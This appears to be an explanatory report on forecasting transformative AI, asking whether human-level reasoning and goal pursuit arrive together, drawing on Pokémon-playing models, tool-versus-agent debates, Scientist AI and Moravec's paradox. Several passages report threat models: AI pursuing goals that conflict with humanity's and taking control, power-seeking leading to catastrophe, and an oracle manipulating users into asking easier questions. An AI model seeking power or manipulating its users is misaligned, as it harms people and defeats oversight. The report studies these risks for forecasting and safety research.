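# Human-Level Capability and Goal Pursuit in Forecasts of Transformative AI

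## What do forecasters mean by human-level, transformative and goal-pursuing AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes human life at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term dates from 2016, and forecasters have since estimated when such AI will arrive by surveying researchers, modelling the growth of computing power, extending measured trends and writing scenarios. Much of this work starts instead from the year in which machines match human thinking, and assumes that they will gain the ability to act on goals in the world at the same time. Forecasters need to justify that assumption for machines, although it is mostly harmless for people, since someone who can plan a journey can usually make one.

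### The model that had read the walkthrough

In February 2025 David Hershey of the AI company Anthropic launched a live stream of its language model, Claude, playing the 1990s Nintendo game Pokémon. The player steers a character through towns, caves and mazes and fights a series of trainers. Ordinary AI tests mark a model's answers to single questions. The computer scientist Graham Neubig explained in Mint's *How playing Pokémon became the ultimate test of AI’s intelligence* that a long game shows whether the model makes progress towards a goal.

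Claude played Pokémon badly. According to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, it once reappeared at a building near the Mt. Moon cave and wrongly concluded that it had got through the cave. One of its better runs got stuck in an endless loop because Claude never worked out that it had to talk to a character named Bill.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that measures AI progress, discussed the case on a podcast. Erdil pointed out that Claude's training text included a great many walkthroughs of this game. A human player stuck at the same spot could ask Claude what to do next and would "probably" get a pretty good answer, yet Claude took about 72 hours to leave Mt. Moon. Barnett had seen the same problem with Operator, OpenAI's agent for using a web browser (an agent is an AI system set up to act through tools over many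 steps, not only to answer). Operator kept going through the same content and could not get to the next page, perhaps because the button was not labelled "next". Barnett thought a language model could have told him where to click if asked, and he could not explain the gap.

Both men made these remarks in conversation, and neither tested the advice he imagined Claude giving. Poor vision also explains some of the failure, since a model may understand the task and still walk into a wall it cannot see. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* reports that the 2025 model needed an overlay to interpret the pixel graphics and had to work out its position again after every move.

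All of this has now happened. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, with a lot of help from the software around it, and Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026. In June 2026 Anthropic claimed that Claude Fable 5 had completed the remake Pokémon FireRed from raw screenshots, without maps or navigation aids. In September an enthusiast had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play the three-dimensional puzzle game Portal to the end. The run took about 24 hours and 3,336 tool calls, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. The game was paused while the model chose its next inputs, and the enthusiast warned against treating the run as a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing systems.

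It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the models. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a post by people who followed the stream closely, lists what changed for the winning run. The developer had added a tool for zooming in on the screen and another for storing screenshots, and the model could send longer sequences of button presses at once. Nobody has rerun the older models with the new software. The previous version of the model spent months on a set of boulder puzzles, and the post attributes its failure to poor vision, saying it could not see the switches. A reader replied that the model often saw the switches as odd-looking tiles but dismissed them as decoration, which would make the failure one of strategy.

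The software can supply even more than that. Downing (2026), in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, describes a system that only picks from a list of options and is not a language model. Its developer says that it finished the game in under a week, with Claude Opus 5 coaching it through dead ends. It makes little sense to ask whether Jev "can pursue a goal" without considering the list and the coach. The ability belongs to all three together, so a forecast of it has to cover all three.

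Erdil had said in advance that he would change his mind somewhat if models got much better at existing Pokémon games, and that competence at games whose walkthroughs they had never seen would sway him more than any growth in AI companies' revenue. These runs meet only the easier condition, because Pokémon and Portal are among the most thoroughly documented games.

### Transformative AI, defined by its effects

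The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, needed a term for the kind of AI it cared about most. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, supplied one, which covers any AI that "precipitates a transition" as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. He knew that this left a lot to judgment, and added a more detailed definition which a system can meet in any of three ways:

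- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It can do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages worldwide.
- It is itself the main driver, for instance as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

As Karnofsky says, neither definition strictly implies the other. He also meant the term to be looser than "human-level". A system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments could speed up science enormously while lacking many abilities that every adult has.

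The verb "precipitates" makes the short definition awkward to apply. Suppose that one year's AI would transform the economy within ten years if AI progress then stopped, and the next year's AI would do it within one. The later system would bring about the transition first and so "precipitate" it, even though the earlier system would have been sufficient. Whether a system counts as transformative therefore depends on its circumstances as well as its capabilities.

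Readers also kept underestimating the size of the change. Talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had accustomed them to something much smaller, so Open Philanthropy published a clarification with a chart of six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. On that chart, the change that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than those associated with the Black Death and both world wars. In a footnote on timing, the funder explained that it expected AI developments might more or less "lock in" such an impact within a few decades, with the impact itself following later. On this view, the industrial revolution's effects may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, though most were still to come.

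In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) distinguish three levels of transformative AI, all involving practically irreversible change. "Narrowly transformative" AI would change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative" AI would change most important parts of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI would alter the course of long-run measures of human progress, as only the agricultural and industrial revolutions have done. Karnofsky uses "transformative AI" for the radical level, so the term can refer to changes of very different size in different texts. This report uses Karnofsky's sense. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define their levels by potential impact, and they think that many separate AI services could together reach even the radical level without a single human-level mind among them.

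Economists' measures are easier to check. Erdil and Barnett use growth of more than 5% a year, sustained for a couple of years, as a sign of a big acceleration, and 30% a year as the mark of explosive growth. An economy that grows at a yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. It doubles in 23 years at 3%, roughly the recent pace of the world economy, in 14 years at 5%, and in less than three years at 30%. But a growth threshold misses part of what Karnofsky had in mind. A leap in surveillance that made some government impossible to remove might hardly affect output.

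### The industrial revolution or a second species

The AI researcher Richard Ngo offers a rival comparison. His *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) likens advanced AI to a second intelligent species. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI with roughly human breadth.) People control what happens to other animals largely because people are more intelligent, and Ngo asks what will happen to people once they share the planet with something more intelligent. He sets out the worry in four steps: people will build AI much more intelligent than themselves; these systems will be autonomous and pursue large-scale goals; those goals will conflict with human ones; and the systems will end up in control of humanity's future.

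Goal pursuit is a separate step in that argument, and the argument fails without it. A species competes for land and food because its members want things. A machine that answered every question better than any human but did nothing between questions would not be a second species in Ngo's sense.

The comparison with the industrial revolution doesn't assume that AI has goals. Steam engines had none, and their owners decided what to use them for. Similarly, an oracle that always gave human scientists the right hypothesis could satisfy Karnofsky's short definition without having goals of its own.

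His detailed definition is more demanding than it looks, though, because a system that does everything scientists do, unaided, has to run a research programme for months, notice when an experiment has failed and try something else. The same goes for most paid work, which Barnett describes as an ongoing process that depends on a lot of accumulated context. So although none of Karnofsky's three routes requires a machine to want anything for itself, two of them seem to require it to pursue goals, while the surveillance route may not.

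### Human-level at what, and whose goals?

Human-level capability means performing at least as well as a person on a range of cognitive tasks. The term is vague unless both the tasks and the person are specified. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, has the most useful catalogue of definitions. Language models drafted most of its text, with researchers directing and checking the work, so it is better used as a guide to the definitions than as an authority on them. The definition in OpenAI's charter covers most economically valuable work. Another sets a far higher bar, requiring AI to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

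The term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) has changed meaning. In Karnofsky's 2016 text, it meant a system that does most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In the later expert surveys, it means unaided machines that do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues use the term both ways in the same review. Comparing an old HLMI date with a new one therefore requires checking which definition each uses.

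Goal pursuit means choosing and carrying out a series of actions towards an outcome, and adjusting to obstacles, regardless of who set the outcome. GPT-6 Astra did this in Portal, where the enthusiast had set the outcome. A system has goals of its own if it works towards outcomes that nobody gave it, which is a much stronger property. The RAND review combines the two when it defines autonomous goal pursuit as independently "formulating and pursuing" complex goals. A forecaster who adopts that definition will either predict too late a date for goal pursuit or treat evidence that a system carries out assigned tasks well as evidence that it has goals of its own.

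Intermediate goals can make it harder to tell whether an AI is pursuing an assigned goal or one of its own. A viewer of the winning Pokémon run noticed that when Claude Opus 4.7 was struggling in a dark tunnel, it left to fetch an item that lights up caves. It didn't need the item, since its software already marked the walkable tiles. Nobody had told it to make the trip, but it did so in service of the outcome it had been given, so this counts as goal pursuit, though clumsy, and not as a goal of its own.

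Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate AI systems' performance and autonomy on separate scales in *Levels of AGI* (2024). The performance scale compares a system with skilled adults: "competent" means at least the 50th percentile, "expert" the 90th, "virtuoso" the 99th, and "superhuman" better than everyone. They apply it separately to narrow and general systems. The autonomy scale runs from a tool under full human control, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to an agent that works on its own. In their account, better performance makes more autonomy possible, but people still choose how much to grant and may sensibly keep a very capable system as a consultant.

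Autonomy is therefore closely related to goal pursuit, but not identical to it. In early 2025, Claude played through the Pokémon cave Mt. Moon for hours without human control, but lacked the skill to make use of that autonomy. A forecast can thus concern how well a system reasons, how well it gets things done, or how far people let it act alone, and progress on one of these doesn't necessarily bring progress on the others.

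### A capability, a product, a changed society

Forecasts also differ in the kind of event they predict. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, then is deployed in widely used products, and later has measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. In their example, a computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both could be right, even though they may seem to disagree, because they are predicting different stages.

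The time between the stages varies widely. U.S. factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A company can also hold a capability back. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to a limited group of cyber defenders and software providers. When it opened a model of the same class to the public in June, it routed most requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to a weaker model.

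Karnofsky's term "transformative AI" covers more than one stage. By his short definition, its arrival date depends on when society changes, but by the first two routes in his detailed definition, it depends on what systems are "capable of", whether or not anyone uses them. Open Philanthropy's "locked in" falls somewhere between the two.

Barnett's own median forecasts put the stages years apart. He expected the capabilities that would suffice for 30% growth in 10 to 15 years, perhaps less, and the growth itself in about 20 years, or slightly more. Part of the gap arises because he was only 70 to 80% sure that such growth would follow, even given a system as good as humans at everything and cheap to run. His probability of the growth can therefore reach 50% only once his probability of the capability has reached 63 to 71% (0.5 / 0.8 to 0.5 / 0.7), so the median for growth falls later than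 the median for capability even if the economy responds immediately.

### Three senses of "separate"

Human-level reasoning and goal pursuit might be separate in existence, in time or as evidence.

Capability and goal pursuit are separate in existence if a system can have one without the other. Because this is a claim about what is possible, one clear example would prove it. Claude's trouble with Pokémon is suggestive, but it isn't a clear example because the model's vision was poor and the task was narrow.

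They are separate in time if they arrive at different dates. For Claude, the gap between having the walkthrough and finishing this game was about fifteen months. To date when a system "can pursue goals", however, forecasters must first decide how long the task may be and how often the system must succeed. Two forecasters with the same expectations can report different gaps because they chose different thresholds.

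Human-level reasoning and goal pursuit are separate as evidence if knowing the date of one does not reveal the date of the other. Two different dates are not enough, because if goal pursuit always trailed reasoning by two years, a forecaster could still work out one date from the other. The less predictable the lag, the less a firm date for human-level reasoning narrows the range of plausible dates for goal pursuit. A forecast that gives only the first date and lets the reader assume the second depends on the lag being short or at least steady, and one game, finished once by each of a few models under changing rules, cannot establish that.

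## Could a system think at human level without pursuing goals?

The answer depends partly on what "think" means, because one of the best-known definitions of machine intelligence includes goal pursuit. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) condensed experts' definitions of human intelligence into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Others define intelligence as the ability to predict or to understand, and by those definitions a system could be highly intelligent without ever acting.

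### Intelligence as success or as prediction

Legg and Hutter turned their sentence into a formula. An environment sends the agent observations and a reward, and the agent sends back actions. The environment determines what earns a reward, so the goal comes from outside the agent. The agent's intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes it. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) informally describes the formula as adding up the agent's performance across all environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no procedure finds K for every environment.

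In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, which wins half the time. Suppose instead that each coin lands heads nine times in ten, and that two players both work this out. The first switches to guessing two heads and wins 81% of the rounds. The second doesn't care about the money, keeps guessing one head and wins 18%. The formula gives the first player a much higher score, even though both understand the coins equally well. Legg and Hutter allow that something could be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without an objective, but they set the possibility aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence.

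"Unobservable" seems too strong, since anyone could ask the second player what the next toss will probably show. Legg and Hutter could reply that the player's answer would then be an action, and its accuracy the reward. Their framework can treat any exam this way.

Definitions based on prediction have the opposite problem. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, imagines two people who both predict rain, only one of whom takes an umbrella. If intelligence is the ability to predict, they are equally intelligent, and a weather-forecasting system is also intelligent to a small degree. Chen finds this unsatisfactory and adds the ability to benefit from one's predictions, which reintroduces goal pursuit.

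Chen borrows his method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that such definitions can be more or less satisfactory but not right or wrong. Carnap noticed that people arguing about "probability" were using one word for two things, degree of confirmation and long-run frequency, and he gave each its own name. Forecasters can do the same with intelligence. As *Measuring Intelligence through Games* notes, Legg and Hutter's formula also works for a smaller set of environments. If each environment is a single question with a graded answer, the score measures how well a system answers questions. If the reward comes only after hundreds of actions, with obstacles on the way, the score measures goal pursuit. Whether a system that scores high on the first set must also score high on the second is a question of fact that no definition can settle.

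### Designs for answering without acting

Four years before he defined transformative AI, the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky used ordinary software to argue that capability can be separated from goal pursuit. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised a charity concerned with the dangers of AI for assuming that advanced systems would be agents. His counterexample was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a user who dislikes the result can change the settings. Karnofsky distinguished two kinds of program that differ only in their final step. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data. A "tool" then explains the result to the user, whereas an "agent" carries out the action.

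Karnofsky responded to three objections. The first was that advanced AI would come from a program rewriting itself, which would inevitably produce an agent. He replied that programmers could let a tool improve itself for a set number of rounds and end up with a better tool. The second was that a tool would have to go out and gather data. Karnofsky thought it could work from the data it had and explain what else would be useful to collect. The third was that people would build agents anyway, in a race for power. He answered that society would then need security measures to stop them. In this last reply he concedes a good deal to a forecaster, because he defends the possibility of tools without showing that people will choose them.

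He also thought programmers could find the dividing line in the code, because intelligence seemed to him to involve listing and scoring options before acting. Today's language models don't fit that description well, because they can write out a command directly, with no visible list of scored options. The dividing line still exists in the surrounding software, which either displays the command or runs it. Developers can easily leave out the code that runs commands, but they can also easily add it later.

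A tool's safety also depends on whether its user can judge the plans it produces. *Tools versus agents*, a response to Karnofsky, describes an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and offers two plans, either to kill all humans or to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Anyone can choose between those, but if a plan has ten thousand steps and the system understands the subject better than the user does, the user has to trust the system's summary. A user who approves every summary only delays the plan.

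An oracle, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses in *Superintelligence* (2014), is a system that can affect the world only by answering questions. Karnofsky insisted that his tool was something else, because people often described oracles as agents trapped in a box. An oracle may well have a goal, such as giving correct answers, and its builders limit only how it can pursue that goal. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that even this goal could cause trouble, because an oracle trying to minimise its future errors has an incentive to make the world more predictable or to manipulate users into asking easier questions.

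Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed using many systems instead of a single mind. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a component, with limited time and resources. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could become as general as any superintelligent agent, although no system in it would have a long-term goal spanning the rest. Individual services could still act, even over many steps, so the proposal leaves plenty of goal pursuit in place even though the collection would reach human-level capability without goals of its own. A project that lasts months would need someone to coordinate the services, and if another service did that job, it would look much like an agent.

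### Scientist AI

The most detailed proposal is the "Scientist AI" described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). It has two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. It would give explanations and probabilities, and its designers would not give it goals to pursue in the world or train it to imitate or please people. The paper proposes using it for scientific research, including research on how to build smarter AI safely, and for checking the actions that other AI agents propose.

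They also argue that a Scientist AI could design experiments without being an agent. It could, for example, calculate how much each possible experiment's result would on average reduce the uncertainty between rival theories, then show a scientist the ranking. Genewein and colleagues discuss a "knowledge-seeking" agent that uses the same quantity to choose its own actions. The two systems could make identical calculations and differ only in that the agent acts on the top-ranked option itself, while the Scientist AI shows it to a scientist.

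A second paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), sets out how the training would work. Ordinary language models learn by continuing human text, so they may pick up human drives along with human knowledge. The paper therefore proposes rewriting the training material first. A document that claims X would enter the dataset as "this source claimed X", and only things like measurements, proofs and the results of computations would enter as facts. The system, called the Predictor, would then estimate the probability that X is true. If someone in a novel begs for their life, the Predictor would treat the sentence as evidence about what people write, rather than learning to beg. To address the problem of the manipulative oracle, the designers would also fix the dataset in advance and never reward a prediction for what happens after somebody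 uses it. The Predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers, but its training would never favour answers with convenient effects.

The paper proves an upper limit on the probability that such training produces a dangerous Predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among candidates with about the same training error, multiplied by how much the training might accidentally favour the dangerous ones. For illustration, if the share were one in a million and the training favoured them a hundredfold, the limit would be one in 10,000. The paper argues that both numbers should be small but doesn't measure them. It also gives requirements for the step that rewrites the sources rather than a finished algorithm.

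Scientist AI is therefore an argument that human-level capability can be separated from goal pursuit, and a working example would be stronger evidence. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) mentions AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. People don't usually consider it an agent, because it only makes predictions. AlphaFold shows that a system can do expert work in one field without pursuing goals, but it isn't human-level across a wide range of tasks.

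### Does thinking well require acting?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that agents would beat tools for two reasons. The simpler reason is that a person has to read a tool's output and act on it, so the owner of an agent has an advantage in any competition where speed or labour costs matter.

His other reason is that learning to act makes a system more intelligent. A system that can act can choose which data to collect, which part of an image to examine, which experiment to run next and how long to keep computing. A system that has learned to make these choices well will also give better answers. Chai and Railton similarly argue that every action tests an expectation, so acting is also a way of learning. They point to AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers argued that it played better as they removed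 human input.

But AlphaZero took all its actions inside a game. A developer can let a system learn by acting in a simulation and then sell it as an adviser, just as chess players use strong programs to analyse their games. This weakens Gwern's second argument as a reason to expect the finished product to act in the world. The product will still have learned how to act, though, and only its owner's decision keeps it from doing so.

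In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that any long project keeps running into obstacles. A system that reaches the intended outcome must therefore keep finding ways around them, whatever they turn out to be. Soares calls this "wanting" based on the system's behaviour alone, and he makes no claim about feelings.

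One route in Karnofsky's detailed definition of transformative AI requires a system to run a research programme unaided, which takes this kind of steering. A question-answering system could avoid it only if a scientist came back after each failure with a new question, and then the scientist would be pursuing the goal. Soares's argument is convincing, partly because finishing a long task despite obstacles is goal pursuit almost by definition. So if "human-level" covers everything that people do at work, a human-level system must pursue goals, and capability could be separated from goal pursuit only for a narrower range of tasks. But the argument doesn't show that the system would have goals of its own.

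Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, objects to arguments that switch between two senses of "goal-directed". Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) examines the claim that economic pressure will produce goal-directed systems, which will then try to take control of everything. In the first half of that claim, the term describes useful systems that complete assigned tasks, but in the second half it describes systems that consistently maximise some outcome across the whole world and for all time. Grace points out that much behaviour lies between the two, and that businesses might want systems far less goal-directed than the extreme.

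Her objection doesn't refute Gwern or Soares, but it limits what a forecaster can take from them. Chai and Railton offer a way to be more specific. They divide agency into seven capacities:

- representing the environment;
- having goals;
- forming expectations about the value of actions;
- making decisions;
- planning and monitoring one's own progress;
- learning from feedback;
- doing all this without outside control.

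A good oracle might excel at the first and have almost none of the fifth or seventh. Forecasters can make the slide Grace describes less likely by stating which of the seven they expect, and how much of each.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

Suppose that somebody does build a system that only predicts. The wrapper argument holds that anyone can turn it into an agent with a short program:

1. Give the predictor a goal and a record of everything so far, and ask what a competent person would do next.
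2. Carry out the answer.
3. Add the result to the record.
4. Repeat until the goal is reached.

Legg and Hutter define an agent as any rule that assigns probabilities to the next action, given the history of actions and observations. A predictor of a competent person's actions already fits this definition. If its predictions were perfect, a system that repeatedly took the actions it predicted would do as well as the person.

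The argument also applies to a Scientist AI, which judges whether statements are true. A program could list possible actions, ask how probable it is that each would achieve a goal, and execute the best. This would be Karnofsky's agent, with the Predictor doing the first step. Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees don't rule out using the Predictor as part of an agent, and they place any agency a system needs in separate software that people can inspect. *AI Safety* (2026), which recommends the design, gives the example of an agentic program that proposes to install a software patch while the Predictor forecasts the consequences. The combined system pursues the goal even though the Predictor doesn't.

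However, the argument shows only that a good enough predictor *of actions* can be made to act. A system that answers questions well may not predict actions well, because people write down their conclusions far more often than each thing they clicked, tried and abandoned along the way. A Pokémon walkthrough, for instance, doesn't record what an experienced player does after walking into a wall.

A subtler gap is the "self-delusions" of systems that learn to act from records of other people's behaviour, which Genewein and colleagues list among the possible weaknesses of current methods. Suppose a predictor is trained on thousands of hospital records in which doctors gave antibiotics for bacterial infections and recommended rest for viral ones. The doctors examined every patient, but the records leave out the examinations. The predictor then takes the doctor's place with a new patient, who is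 equally likely to have either kind of infection. It predicts "antibiotic" with a probability of one half, and suppose the program picks that answer and prescribes the drug. Because doctors in the records gave antibiotics only for bacterial infections, the predictor now treats a bacterial infection as certain. The true probability is still one half, because the program's own guess is not evidence about the patient's illness.

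A system can avoid this mistake if it distinguishes between seeing an action and taking one. Bengio and colleagues build that distinction into their Predictor, so in this respect it would work better in a wrapper than an ordinary language model would. The wrapper would still need someone or something to suggest promising actions to ask about. Ten options at each of 20 steps give 10^20 possible sequences, and Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force search fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems.

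In the spring of 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, programmers tried running the model in a loop to pursue goals. Auto-GPT and BabyAGI prompted it to break a goal into tasks, carried them out with tools such as web search, and fed back the results. These programs took very little time to write, but they didn't make the model competent at pursuing goals. They were hugely popular but not very useful, because they tended to repeat themselves, lose track of the goal and run up bills.

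Agents have since become far more capable. Genewein and colleagues mention one project that moved a 500,000-line codebase to another programming language in under two weeks. But developers have changed the predictor as well as the wrapper. They now also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, and give them tools, more time to reason and more elaborate surrounding software. Today's agents are therefore poor evidence that a wrapper around a pure predictor would have worked. Genewein and colleagues call it an open question how far this training teaches models to make decisions, and how far the surrounding software supplies what a predictor lacks. If the extra training was necessary, a forecast date for human-level answers may be too early for human-level action, since the training takes time and may be harder to do.

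The philosopher Luciano Floridi reverses the question in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), where he argues that AI has separated the ability to act successfully from any need to be intelligent. In his view, language models process text very successfully without understanding any of it. Under Legg and Hutter's definition this would be a contradiction, because they define intelligence as success across many environments. Under a more demanding definition, Floridi is clearly right about simple cases. Chai and Railton describe the larva of a sponge, which has no proper nervous system but swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. They also count a robot vacuum cleaner as a modest kind of agent.

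Whether he is right about language models depends on what "understanding" requires, and better performance won't settle that for someone who denies that performance shows understanding. His claim is still a useful warning to forecasters who expect reasoning first and action later. A system may be able to do some jobs in the world long before it can reason like a person, especially if people simplify its surroundings.

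### Will people keep them apart?

If human-level thinking and goal pursuit can be separated but are easy to combine, a forecast of goal pursuit has to consider what people will want to build. Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, made this an explicit premise in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power over people.

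Carlsmith estimated a 65% chance that it would be possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 and, if so, an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build and use them. He reasoned that planning is useful for many tasks, and that it might also result from the easiest training methods or emerge as a by-product of making systems more sophisticated.

Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 52% chance that such systems are feasible and the incentives to build them are strong. That leaves a 13% chance (0.65 × 0.2) that people could build them but have no strong reason to. The 13% is the closest thing in his report to a forecast that people will keep capability and goal pursuit apart, but it is rough, since people sometimes resist strong incentives and sometimes build things without them. The 65% can't be used as a forecast of human-level thinking, because his first premise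 combines capability with planning.

After adding four further premises, about whether the systems would seek power and succeed, Carlsmith estimated a roughly 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. In 2022 he raised this to more than 10%. Reviewers of the report gave estimates ranging from a tiny fraction of 1% to more than 75%. In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, went through the same premises and estimated a much lower risk than he did. Because each estimate is the product of six probabilities, readers can infer little from it about incentives. Two people can agree entirely that companies will want agents and still differ a hundredfold on the risk of catastrophe.

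The incentives have become easier to observe since 2021. Bengio and colleagues wrote that by early 2025 the leading AI companies were increasingly focused on general-purpose agents, a trend their proposal is meant to counter. Chai and Railton cite a survey by IBM and Morning Consult in which 99% of 1,000 developers of business AI said they were exploring or developing agents. "Exploring" may involve little commitment, and IBM sells such software. Even so, these reports are hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's view in 2012 that tools should be the default picture of advanced AI. Current agents don't necessarily have all the properties in Carlsmith's definition, but demand for systems that plan and act now exists.

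*From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter wrote with other Google DeepMind researchers, takes much the same view of the future. It accepts that it is "theoretically possible to decouple high-level cognitive capability from agency". It also holds that a question-answering model in lasting contact with the world is already an agent, though it can act only by producing text and has limited control over events. On this account, an oracle and an autonomous agent differ in degree, and developers can move an oracle towards autonomy by giving it more ways to act and checking it less often.

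Genewein and colleagues expect capability and goal pursuit to end up in the same systems. Human feedback is slow and expensive, which creates pressure to reduce it, and they think the most influential systems will probably combine high capability with full autonomy. This seems the best-supported position, given how little a wrapper costs and how many companies already want agents. But they offer it as a judgment in a short discussion, without a probability or a date. A forecaster who accepts it still has to estimate how many years the change will take.

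## Is pursuing goals harder to build than reasoning?

The length of the delay depends largely on how hard goal pursuit is to build. If it is no harder than reasoning, capable agents should follow soon after capable question-answering systems, and a forecaster can almost ignore the delay. There are two main arguments that it is harder. The first is that the skills people use to get things done evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning evolved in very little time. The second is that a system may need far more training experience to learn planning, because a bad plan may take months to fail, while a wrong answer is apparent at once.

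### The skills that everyone has

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* illustrates this with a robot built to beat chess grandmasters. Choosing the moves is easy compared with physically making them on the board.

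Moravec's own explanation was that evolution has had longer to improve the older skills. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, develops this argument by comparing AI systems with the brain. He estimates that the brain does the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 arithmetic operations a second. A person reaches 30 after roughly a billion seconds, by which time the brain has done 10^23 to 10^25 operations. The leading AI systems of 2024 used more computation than that in training, and far more data than a person receives. Erdil concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for the tasks where these systems still did worse than people.

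Evolution would have produced such algorithms only for skills that are both old and very valuable for survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Basic communication is old, but an animal gains little by being good at it when the rest of its species is bad at it. The reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too recent.

Nobody can directly measure how strongly evolution selected for a skill, so Erdil suggests looking at how much people differ in it. Strong selection leaves little variation. No one has a metabolism ten times as efficient as their neighbour's, but one mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another. People tend to judge a skill's difficulty by how far the best outdo the average, so they think of chess as hard and muscle control as easy, though for machines chess should be the easier of the two.

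On their podcast, Erdil and Barnett said that raising computers from a club player's level at chess (a rating of about 1200) to a world champion's (2800) required about a 100,000-fold improvement in computing and software. Human brains differ far less than that in size and energy use. Erdil inferred that evolution never optimised people for chess, so accidents of genes and upbringing leave some people enormously better at it than others. As a contrasting example, Barnett gave assembling IKEA furniture, which most people can do and which practice does little to improve.

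Erdil then applies the argument to agency, by which he means carrying out plans, adapting them when circumstances change and doing simple tasks with reasonable competence. Almost everyone has these abilities to some extent, so people rarely notice them, and by his reasoning they should be among the hardest to copy.

This last step is weaker than the rest. In his 2024 essay, Erdil is pessimistic mainly about perception and movement, and expects car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to keep their jobs longest. He expects AI to take on substantial parts of senior management early, because managers differ so much in ability. But running a company involves making plans and adapting them over many years. By Erdil's own test, everyday competence should be hard to build and large-scale planning comparatively easy, although he also expects a severe shortage of training data for management. "Agency"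 seems to cover several skills with different evolutionary histories.

The paradox is also disputed. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan contends, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), that it reveals more about what AI technologists value than about the facts. Erdil's essay includes a case that fits it poorly. Software matched people at outlining the cats in a photograph during the 2010s, before any computer could hold a fluent conversation, even though sight is far older than language. Erdil claims only a tendency, and calls human variation "one signal among many".

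### What each new ability cost

Barnett doubted that AI would take long to develop agency. AI mastered games such as Go and StarCraft in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s, and mathematics and reasoning in the middle of the decade. If only three or four such domains are left, he argued, AI would master them in 10 to 15 years at the same pace.

Erdil replied that computing power had grown unusually fast over the period and could not keep growing at that rate past the end of the decade. He estimated that progress in those three domains had relied on a billionfold increase. Barnett agreed that another increase of that size was a lot to ask for.

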